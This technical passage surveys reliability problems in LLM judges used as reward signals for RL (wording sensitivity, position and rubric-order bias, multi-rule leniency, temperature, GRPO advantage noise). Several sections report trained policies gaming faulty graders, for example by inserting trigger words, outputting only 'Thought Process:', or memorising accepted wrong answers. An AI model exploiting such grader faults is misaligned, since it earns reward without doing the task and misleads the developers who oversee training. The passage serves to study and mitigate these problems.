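Comparing a judge with human ratings would probably not reveal how sensitive it is to the prompt's wording. On three datasets, the correlation between judge and human scores differed by at most 0.02 between the default wording and the best one. Different wordings lead to different scores for individual answers, but the scores match human ratings about equally well on average. Changing the wording sometimes changes the overall ranking too. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models, it altered 43.3% of the rank positions they compared on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, but none on everyday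 dialogue.

They propose running all five wordings and keeping the score that more than half of them return. This raised the correlation with human ratings to between 0.55 and 0.63 on the three datasets, against 0.54 to 0.55 for the plain average of the five scores. However, on tasks with more than two possible scores, no score had a majority in 41% of cases. Falling back on the average for those cases gave correlations of 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, which is higher than plain averaging on one dataset and lower on two. A training run needs a reward for every answer, so it would have to use the version with the fallback, which has no clear advantage over plain averaging.

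Five calls per answer are expensive, so Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority. If it expects a match, the judge stops after one call. They report that this cuts the average from 5 calls to 1.99 and recovers 86% of the decisions that all five wordings would give. The calculation is

$$0.694 \times 1 + 0.306 \times 4.25 \approx 1.99,$$

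where 4.25 is the average number of calls needed when the judge does continue. But 0.694 is the share of *stable* cases that the classifier recognises, and the formula applies it to every case. On tasks with more than two scores, the first verdict matched the majority only 44% of the time. With the classifier's reported error rates, that mix implies about three calls per answer, still a saving but a smaller one.

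Subasic and colleagues also did not compare five wordings with five repeats of one wording, so some of the benefit may come simply from judging more than once.

### Order effects with one answer in the prompt

Pointwise judging removes the order of the answers, but the prompt still contains other lists. A rubric usually describes each score from 1 to 5, so choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer options in certain positions. Each judge scored the same text under ten arrangements of the five score descriptions, with every score appearing in every position exactly twice. A judge that ignored the arrangement would choose each position 20% of the time. The table gives results for four of the six judges on machine-written summaries.

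| Judge | Chose the first option listed | Chose the last option listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias differs by model, as it does for pairs of answers. When the rubric runs from 1 to 5, GPT-OSS-20B leans towards low scores and Gemma-3-27B towards high ones, so no single order suits both. Telling the judges to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, and writing the rubric as prose instead of a list made it about a fifth larger. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias most, by about a third. Changing the number of scores did not remove the bias, and scales with two or nine points tended to show more of it than scales with three or five.

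When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues moved each criterion through every position in the list and found that its position affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest change in a criterion's average score was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove the effect of reordering a rubric, because reordering changes some answers' scores more than others. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt, first using scores from the rubric in its usual order and then using scores averaged over the ten arrangements. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no average preference for any position, it changed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes are probably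 broken ties, because one arrangement at temperature zero mostly returns the same whole number each time, while an average over ten can separate tied answers.

While grading a financial advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. This led them to test other changes to the scoring prompt, at temperature zero, in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench, a collection of 2,780 answers with human ratings.

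| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 46.2% |
| Scores listed in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A instead of 1 to 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals instead of 1 to 5 | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| A reference answer worth 5 points added | 45.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |

These figures have no baseline from repeating the same prompt, so an unknown part of each is noise between repeats. Most of the changes were also small. GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.19 to 0.29 points on average in the first four rows. The differences between rows are still informative because each column uses the same judge and answers.

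The last row differs from the others because a reference answer gives the judge new information. Adding one generally brought scores from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a Mistral model closer to human ratings, so a high rate of change here partly reflects better judging. But when Li, Dou and colleagues added a reference worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answer under review a similar score. The researchers recommend using only full-mark references.

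They also suggest unconventional formats, such as descending scores or letters, because these sometimes improved accuracy. The gains depended on the judge. Roman numerals, for example, mostly helped GPT-4o and mostly hurt DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models, so a format chosen this way needs retesting whenever the judge changes.

### More lenient verdicts in longer lists

The other rules in a prompt can change how a judge applies one rule, even when their order stays fixed. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a parent asks whether a 10-year-old can take melatonin for sleep. The assistant gives dosing figures and says that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given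 a list of 57 rules that included it.

The researchers, from Princeton University and the research programme MATS, call this multi-rule inconsistency. They simplified OpenAI's published rules for its models into 57 short ones and gave six judges 500 user-assistant exchanges. In one call, the judge saw the whole list, ruled on every item and then gave an overall verdict. In separate calls, it saw one rule at a time. They repeated every call five times at temperature 1 and averaged the results to keep random variation between repeated calls from being mistaken for an effect of the list.

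Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full list, and it was almost always lower. Many of the largest shifts were in rules about style, such as being warm or concise. But all six judges were also less likely to find violations of a rule that forbids a model from pursuing its own objectives.

Liao and colleagues also measured whole verdicts. If a breach of any rule is a breach of the list, the overall verdict Y_C should equal the most severe verdict on any single rule,

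$$Y_C = \max_i Y_{c_i},$$

with 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for none. The share of exchanges that broke this equation rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. The judges were almost perfectly consistent with the rule-by-rule verdicts they had written in the same call, so they could combine verdicts correctly. They had read the individual rules differently.

Part of that rise with length would happen even without any leniency. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate calls, and its errors are independent, 57 calls produce at least one false alarm 44% of the time, compared with 2% for two calls. The rates for individual rules don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence.

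The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a written verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less consistent, Claude Haiku 5.5 among them.
- **Training the judge.** They trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO, rewarding overall verdicts that matched the most severe of its own separate verdicts. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of the verdicts on single rules.
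- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated process had one model revise the list while another searched for cases that remained ambiguous. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges newly consistent and about 4% newly inconsistent. Both added explicit priorities and exemptions.

Consistency doesn't determine which reading is right. Liao and colleagues used training to make the overall verdict follow the separate ones, but they consider the opposite choice equally valid. Surrounding rules can legitimately limit a rule, as they do in law. Still, they cite an earlier benchmark, *RubricEval*, in which separate calls gave better results. In a blog post about the work, they also suggest that training contributes to the problem, because developers typically reward models rule by rule and then expect them to follow the whole list.

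Rubrics used for rewards have the same weakness. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt, even for the same answer. When the shift makes the judge more lenient, subtracting the group mean does not cancel the effect, because leniency helps only the answers that break a rule. An answer whose violation is excused gets the same score as a compliant one, so the policy learns nothing from the difference. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues' small judge produced so many groups without a training signal when a single call covered every criterion. *Autorubric* avoids the interference by judging each criterion in a separate call, and reuses the cached start of the prompt to limit the cost.

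### Why temperature zero leaves template sensitivity in place

Setting the temperature to zero looks like an easy cure for an inconsistent judge. Before a language model picks a token, it gives each candidate k a number zₖ, and the temperature T turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

As the sampling temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the candidate with the highest logit approaches one, so repeated calls return the same verdict. But the logits depend on the prompt, so rewording it can give a different candidate the highest logit.

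Suppose "pass" leads "fail" by 0.4 under wording A and trails it by 0.4 under wording B.

| Temperature | Pass rate, wording A | Pass rate, wording B | Agreement on repetition | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The judge's leanings are the same in both rows. The wording determines every verdict at temperature 0, but repeat noise nearly hides its effect at temperature 1. Temperature 0 also turns a random error into a fixed one, so averaging more calls doesn't change the verdict. Averaging many calls at temperature 1 would show that the judge is close to undecided under either wording.

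Measurements fit this account. In *Prompt Lottery*, raising the temperature from almost zero to 0.7 reduced agreement between identical runs from 0.89 to 0.39, about the same as the 0.40 agreement after rewording at near-zero temperature. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested ten models on a related task, sorting film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. Reversing the numbers attached to the grades changed 8.5% to 19.5% of the answers at temperature zero. At 0.7, the effect was distinguishable from the variation between repeated runs for only six of the ten models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, changed 14.5% of its answers after the reversal and 13.0% after a plain repeat.

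A judge can change its rating at temperature zero even when the prompt stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran at temperature zero and repeated its own coherence rating only 67% of the time. It therefore isn't always safe to attribute every change at temperature zero to the prompt, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues do. Possible causes of the noise include small rounding differences in the hardware, which can change the model's choice between two closely ranked tokens, and the hidden text that some services generate before the visible answer. In the film review study, the four models whose noise masked the effect also produced the most hidden text, although that doesn't prove that the text caused the noise. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.7, don't accept a temperature setting.

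Repeating a call is therefore a poor remedy for template sensitivity. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that the preference for certain positions in the rubric stayed about the same from temperature 0 to 1. They also tested how much extra calls at temperature 0 improved correlation with human ratings. Ten repeats of one rubric order achieved 8% of the improvement from ten different orders, while three different orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%.

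## What judge error does to the training signal

Judge errors affect the policy through the advantages. Random errors raise an answer's score in one group and lower a similar answer's score in the next, so they largely cancel over many updates and mainly slow training. Systematic errors shift the advantages in the same direction each time, so the policy learns to produce the kinds of answers the judge overrates.

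*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic errors for graders that return 0 or 1. Errors are random if the chance of a mistaken grade depends only on whether the answer is correct. They are systematic if that chance also depends on the question or the answer's text, as when a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain word.

### Random error mostly slows learning

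Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect of random error under GRPO. If a grader accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a good answer earns 0.5 more on average. They call this difference J. With p as the probability that the policy gives a bad answer, η as the learning rate and σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, p changes over time according to

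$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

As long as J is positive, p falls towards zero, and noise affects only how fast it falls. At J = 0, training doesn't push the policy in either direction, and below zero the policy gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted test results, and training switched from improving the model to making it worse near J = 0, as the theory predicts.

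Real runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can leave the final model worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that at J = 0.3 the Python model scored 16.0 when the grader erred mostly by rejecting good code and 14.6 when it erred mostly by accepting bad code, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. It adds that the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model makes the policy settle at a level that depends on J, so training for longer may not close the gap.

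Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one surveyed study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In another study, reversing rewards for up to 15% of whole groups did little damage, but reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A judge's repeat noise is the more harmful kind because it affects answers individually.

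A better test score after training doesn't prove that the grader was informative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 use a Qwen model.

### Systematic error becomes behaviour

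Egashira and colleagues added faults to a correct grader and used it to train two models on decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the grader accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they learned to write code-like text and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

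The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A rare trigger can come to dominate a model's answers if using it earns enough reward compared with answering normally, because each success makes the trigger more common. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little reward, and the models did not exploit it.

LLM judges have exploitable faults of this sort. One judge in the survey approved answers just for opening as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up being only the words "Thought Process:". In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

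Subtler errors can also spread. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes 814 training runs in which models answered factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training set about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" to 98% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had known. It still had the knowledge, because it answered 94% of them correctly when "I don't know" was blocked.

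To check the cause, Yue and Vance changed only those 12 verdicts in a copy of a more lenient judge's decisions. Accepting all 12 led Llama to refuse questions about 5% of the unseen capitals, and rejecting all 12 led it to refuse 90%. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

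When a grader's errors had no pattern, the policy learned to exploit them only on the training questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance. A judge at temperature zero can cause the same memorisation when a short answer recurs. A long essay almost never recurs word for word, so the greater danger with essays is a judge's preference that affects many of them. For example, when a grader in the same study favoured long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

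### The chance that an advantage has the right sign

Most judges give graded scores, so classifying each judgment as right or wrong is too coarse. A more useful measure is how often an answer that is better than its group's average receives a positive advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this rate for random error.

Let Rⱼ be the true quality of answer j and let the judge return Rⱼ + ξⱼ. The errors ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance σ². Subtracting the group mean leaves

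$$\Delta_j + (\xi_j - \bar\xi), \qquad \Delta_j = R_j - \bar R .$$

The answer's own error is also part of the mean, so it counts with weight 1 − 1/G, and each of the other G − 1 errors counts with weight −1/G. The variance of the error that remains is

$$\sigma^2\left[\left(1-\tfrac1G\right)^2 + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\right] = \sigma^2\left(1-\tfrac1G\right).$$

For a better-than-average answer, the sign is right whenever this remaining error is greater than −Δⱼ. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the advantage but never its sign. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the chance of the right sign is therefore

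$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta_j|}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right).$$

The same expression holds for a worse-than-average answer, whose advantage should be negative. For an answer one standard deviation from the group mean, Δⱼ² equals the variance of true quality within the group. Its ratio to σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, which gives

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right).$$

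About two thirds of normally distributed values lie closer to the mean than one standard deviation, so this is an optimistic figure, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging over all answers, with normally distributed gaps, gives

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right).$$

The table shows both probabilities for groups of eight.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Answer one standard deviation from the mean | Average over all answers |
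|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

When error and quality vary equally, training pushes about a quarter of the answers in the wrong direction. The policy can still improve, because the wrong pushes are smaller on average and have no common direction. Larger groups don't make the signs more reliable. At a ratio of 1, the one-standard-deviation figure is 0.86 for 8 answers and 0.85 for 16. But larger groups do let errors cancel across more answers in the update.

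The formula assumes independent errors. Zheng and colleagues warn that errors are correlated among answers to the same question and that this lowers the effective ratio, but the effect depends on the form of the correlation. If a confusing question leads a judge to score every answer too low, subtracting the group mean removes the shared part of the error. When every pair of errors has correlation c, the remaining variance is σ²(1 − c)(1 − 1/G). At a ratio of 1, a correlation of 0.5 then raises the chance of the right sign from 0.86 to 0.93.

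Correlated errors do harm when they affect only part of the group. If four of eight answers use headings and the judge scores headings higher, the bonus separates the group by style. With yes-or-no rewards, a checker that can't parse the format shared by all the correct answers also does harm, because it gives every answer 0. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors that rule-based mathematics checkers made within groups of eight. Some of this correlation comes from mixing easy questions, on which checkers rarely err, with hard ones. This figure isn't enough to tell whether the errors would cancel, since that depends on which answers they affect.

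### Why similar answers magnify the noise

When judge errors are independent, quality accounts for SNR / (1 + SNR) of the variance in a group's scores, and error accounts for the rest. Quality's share is 80% at an SNR of 4, 50% at 1 and 20% at 0.25. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the advantages have a variance of 1 whatever that share is. As the answers become more alike in quality, error makes up more of the advantages, but the advantages don't shrink.

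Suppose four answers are equally good and the judge scores them 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. The standard deviation is 0.071 and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A group whose correct scores were 6, 7, 7 and 8 would get the same advantages. A judge that is accurate enough early in training may therefore be too noisy later, if the policy's answers to each question converge.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains how variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the advantages in the example would be only −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. DAPO drops groups whose rewards are all equal, but it would keep this one because the scores differ slightly.

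Yes-or-no rewards limit the magnification. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with eight answers, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.50, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. With fractional rewards, a nonzero standard deviation can be much smaller. In the paper's film recommendation task, the reward for a title could be the share of people who had suggested it. If only one answer in a group received a nonzero reward, a title suggested by one person in 40 gave that answer the same advantage as a title suggested by all 40.

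One run with this fractional reward failed after about 850 steps, when the policy suddenly drifted far from its reference model. Another model trained normally with the same reward after the researchers added controls on answer length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation improved its results. The division is therefore risky with fine-grained scores, but removing it does not always help.

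### How large the error is in practice

Zheng and colleagues estimated the judge's error on travel plans for groups of 2, 3, 5 or 8 people with conflicting wishes. They wrote 60 plans of low, medium or high quality and made 55 variants of each. The variants changed only the presentation, such as the wording, the headings or the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Each variant kept the original itinerary and satisfied or broke the same requirements. Three judges scored every variant from 1 to 10 at temperature zero, and rescored each unchanged original five times. The table gives the variance of the scores for the high-quality plans.

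| Judge | Two travellers: repeats | Two travellers: variants | Eight travellers: repeats | Eight travellers: variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 1.22 |

Gemini-3-Flash always gave the same text the same score, so testing it by repetition would have revealed no error. But with eight travellers, its scores for equivalent plans had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Discussing the travellers in a different order raised one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave five orderings of the same plan scores from 3.5 to 8.3. Its scores for the same text sometimes varied as much as its scores for different orderings, so not all of its spread comes from presentation.

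A template change affects the prompt for a whole group, but presentation differs from answer to answer, so error from presentation directly affects the comparison between answers. If the true quality of the plans in a group of eight has a standard deviation of 1 point and the error variance is 1.46, a plan one standard deviation from the mean has an 81% chance of being scored on the correct side of the group's mean. If the standard deviation is half a point, the chance falls to 67%. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much true quality varies among a policy's own answers, so the real ratio of that variation to the error is unknown.

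The effect of presentation on the judge's scores is also not purely random. Gemini-3-Flash's error is completely reproducible, and if the judge consistently gives higher scores to one way of presenting a plan, the policy can learn to present plans that way. The estimate also assumes that the variants deserve equal scores. A language model wrote many of them from a structured record of the plan's facts, but some may have been clearer than others.

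### Unstable weights, and what happened in training

Zheng and colleagues trace part of the error to the way a judge balances the travellers. Suppose one traveller's satisfaction is 8 and the other's is 2. Equal weights give a score of 5, but weights of 60% and 40% give 5.6. If both travellers were at 5, the change in weights would have no effect. When each of n travellers' weights varies by chance with variance v, and the weights always sum to 1, the resulting variance in the score is

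$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\; v\; \mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where Var(u) is the variance of satisfaction across the travellers. Averaging repeated calls can reduce this variation, but the result approaches the judge's own average weights, which may not be the ones the developer wants.

Their remedy, DecompR, sets the weights from the travellers' requests before any plan exists, giving more weight to travellers who are harder to satisfy. The judge then rates the plan for each traveller separately, and software tools check facts where possible. The researchers used GRPO to train copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DecompR and three other scoring methods, then tested each copy on 650 new tasks. The variances below come from Gemini-3-Flash's scores for medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers.

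| Reward | Score variance | Group utility after training | Fairness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1.57 | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Rubric with fixed weights | 0.82 | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 2.22 | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| DecompR | 0.75 | 7.07 | 49.8 |
| No reinforcement learning | – | 6.17 | 48.1 |

DecompR had the lowest variance and the best results, but lower variance didn't always lead to better results. The rubric had about half the variance of the single overall score and led to slightly lower utility. DecompR also changes what the reward measures, through its fact checks and its extra weight on demanding travellers, so its gain can't be credited to steadier scores alone. Unstable weights are an unlikely explanation too, because they accounted for only 2% to 7% of the score variance. DecompR's fairness advantage over the single overall score rises from 2.7% on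 easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, but its utility advantage falls from 11.2% to 5.8%, so Zheng and colleagues' claim that its advantage grows on harder tasks holds only for fairness.

### When slot bias cancels within a group

Position bias may be harmless or serious in training, depending on how rewards are computed from the comparisons. A common design compares each of the policy's answers with one reference answer. Xu and colleagues, for example, use the policy's temperature-zero answer. Suppose the reference is always in the same slot and the judge adds a constant bonus b to whatever is there.

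If the reward is the score margin (the answer's score minus the reference's), a bonus of b to the reference lowers every reward by b, and subtracting the group mean cancels the change. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the bonus can change which answers win. The table shows four answers with true margins of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

| Bonus to the reference | Advantages from margins | Wins and losses | Advantages from wins and losses |
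|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With a bonus of 1, the second answer loses to the reference despite being better, and training discourages it as strongly as the worst answer. With a bonus of 2, every answer loses and the group provides no signal. The bonus has the same effect as choosing a better reference answer. It never gives a worse answer a higher reward than a better one, but it can give both the same reward.

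The cancellation depends on subtracting the group mean. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares every answer with one chosen at random from the same group and uses the result, 1 for a win and −1 otherwise, directly as the advantage. With an unbiased judge, wins and losses should balance on average. But when Jia and colleagues gave Claude-3.5-Sonnet pairs in balanced order, it favoured the first answer about 60% of the time. If the answer being scored always came first, such a judge would give it an average advantage of about 0.2 regardless of quality. Jia and colleagues trained their own judge, and they discard groups in which wins or losses dominate, which in a group of 16 means 13 or more of either. A strong slot bias would therefore also cause many groups to be discarded.

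Even with margins, the bonus cancels only if it is the same for every answer, and a judge's preferred slot can vary from pair to pair. Any difference in the bonus between answers remains in the advantages as error.

Shuffling the order of each comparison is a common precaution, but it turns the bias into noise instead of removing it. A constant bonus of b becomes +b or −b at random, with mean zero and variance b². For margins against a single reference, this is worse than a fixed order, in which the bonus cancels. For wins and losses, the effect depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 1, the answers in the table win 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of the time, so on average the policy can still learn that the second answer is better than the fourth. With a bonus of 2, all four win half the time. A fixed order would produce no update from this group, but a random order usually produces a full-sized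 update in a random direction.

The answers in a group are interchangeable samples from the same policy, so when the judge compares them with each other, slot bias becomes noise as long as the display order ignores their content. This holds even if the software always shows the earlier-sampled answer first. Over many groups, the bias favors no type of answer, but the noise within one group can be severe. With that order and a judge that always picks the first slot, the first of four answers wins all three of its comparisons, the second wins two, the third one and the fourth none. The resulting rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 look like a clear ranking of quality but depend only on the order in which the answers were sampled.

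## Judging in both orders

A bonus for the first slot helps answer X in one order and answer Y in the other, but the difference in quality between them stays the same. Judging the pair in both orders therefore gives two measurements of X's lead over Y, with the same quality difference but a slot bonus of opposite sign.

### Four ways to handle the order

As before, d is X's lead over Y in quality, now measured in points, and b is the bonus for the first slot. The judge's score for X minus its score for Y is

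$$g_1 = d + b \ \text{ with X first}, \qquad g_2 = d - b \ \text{ with Y first}.$$

The average of the two gaps is d, and half their difference is b. If d is 0.5 and b is 1, the gap is 1.5 with X first and −0.5 with Y first, so the judge prefers whichever answer comes first.

The remedy that needs the least compute is to judge each pair once, in a random order. In this example, the gap is then 1.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The average is correct, which is why *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* recommends random order for large-scale evaluations. But the worse answer wins half the time, so the bias becomes noise in the rewards.

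Order averaging calls the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averages each answer's two scores. Wang and colleagues introduced it as balanced position calibration. If a judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first, and X deserves 7.5 and Y deserves 7.0, they get 8.5 and 7.0 with X first, then 7.5 and 8.0 with Y first. The averages are 8.0 and 7.5. Both are half a point too high, but the gap is correct. If every answer in a group appears equally often in each position, subtracting the group mean removes the extra half point.

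The agreement rule also uses two calls, but an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. Any other result, including the one in this example, is a tie. The MT-Bench paper calls this the conservative option and uses it in its experiments, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it.

A developer can also estimate b from a sample of pairs and subtract it from the gap in later single calls. If the estimate is 1, the corrected gap is 0.5 in either order. An estimate of 0.8 leaves 0.2 points of bias, so the corrected gap is 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the order.

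Repeat noise adds to the error. In the table, s² is the variance of the noise in one call's gap, and b̂ is the estimate of b. The noise is assumed to be independent between calls.

| Method | Calls per pair | Gap in the example | Mean squared error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 1.5 or −0.5 | s² + b² |
| Order averaging | 2 | 0.5 | s²/2 |
| Agreement rule | 2 | tie | no gap returned |
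| Subtracting an estimate | 1, plus the estimation sample | 0.5 if b̂ = b | s² + (b − b̂)² |

### What ties do to a group

When the judge only names a winner, order averaging and the agreement rule give the same result if a tie counts as half a win. They differ when the judge returns scores, because averaging keeps the size of the gap. They also differ when the judge can declare a tie. A win in one order and a tie in the other average to 0.75, but the agreement rule counts them as a tie.

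Suppose four answers deserve scores of 8.0, 7.6, 7.2 and 6.4. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and its only error is to add 1 point to whichever answer comes first. Under the agreement rule, two answers tie unless their deserved scores differ by more than 1 point. An answer's reward is the share of the other answers it beats, with each tie counting as half a win.

| True score | Advantage from averaged scores | Reward under the agreement rule | Advantage under the agreement rule |
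|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 7.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 7.2 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6.4 | −1.52 | 0.17 | −1.63 |

The averaged scores give the same advantages as the true scores would. The agreement rule never ranks a worse answer above a better one here, but it gives the two best answers the same reward.

Ties can also be useful when a noisy judge grades nearly identical answers, because the information that the agreement rule discards may be mostly noise. If all four answers were within a point of each other, every pair would tie and the group would produce no update. With averaged scores, GRPO would magnify the remaining repeat noise.

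The MT-Bench paper gives an idea of how common ties could be. It tested position bias on two GPT-3.5 answers to each of 80 questions, sampled much as a policy samples a group. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The agreement rule would have turned about a third of GPT-4's pairs and three quarters of Claude-v1's into ties. Recent general-purpose judges usually change fewer verdicts, but this test used unusually similar answers.

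A conflict between the two orders also marks a pair as difficult. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times in each order on 80 pairs, then had people judge the 16 pairs with the most mixed verdicts. This raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8%, a gain of nine correct verdicts. But the same people's majority opinion defined the correct verdict, so any pair sent to them was counted as correct. Sending 16 random pairs would have corrected about six, so choosing pairs by conflict corrected about three more.

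### When the judge returns a probability

Some judges return the probability that X wins. A common model adds the slot bonus to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. With d and b now measured in log-odds, X wins with probability σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second, where

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The average of the two probabilities favours X if their sum exceeds 1. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the second probability equals 1 − σ(b − d), and therefore

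$$\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b) - 1 = \sigma(b+d) - \sigma(b-d).$$

Since σ is strictly increasing, the right-hand side is positive exactly when b + d > b − d, or equivalently when d > 0. The average therefore favours the right answer for every finite b, positive or negative.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and shows that averaging pulls the probability towards one half. The table shows the effect for d = 0.5.

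| Slot effect b | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
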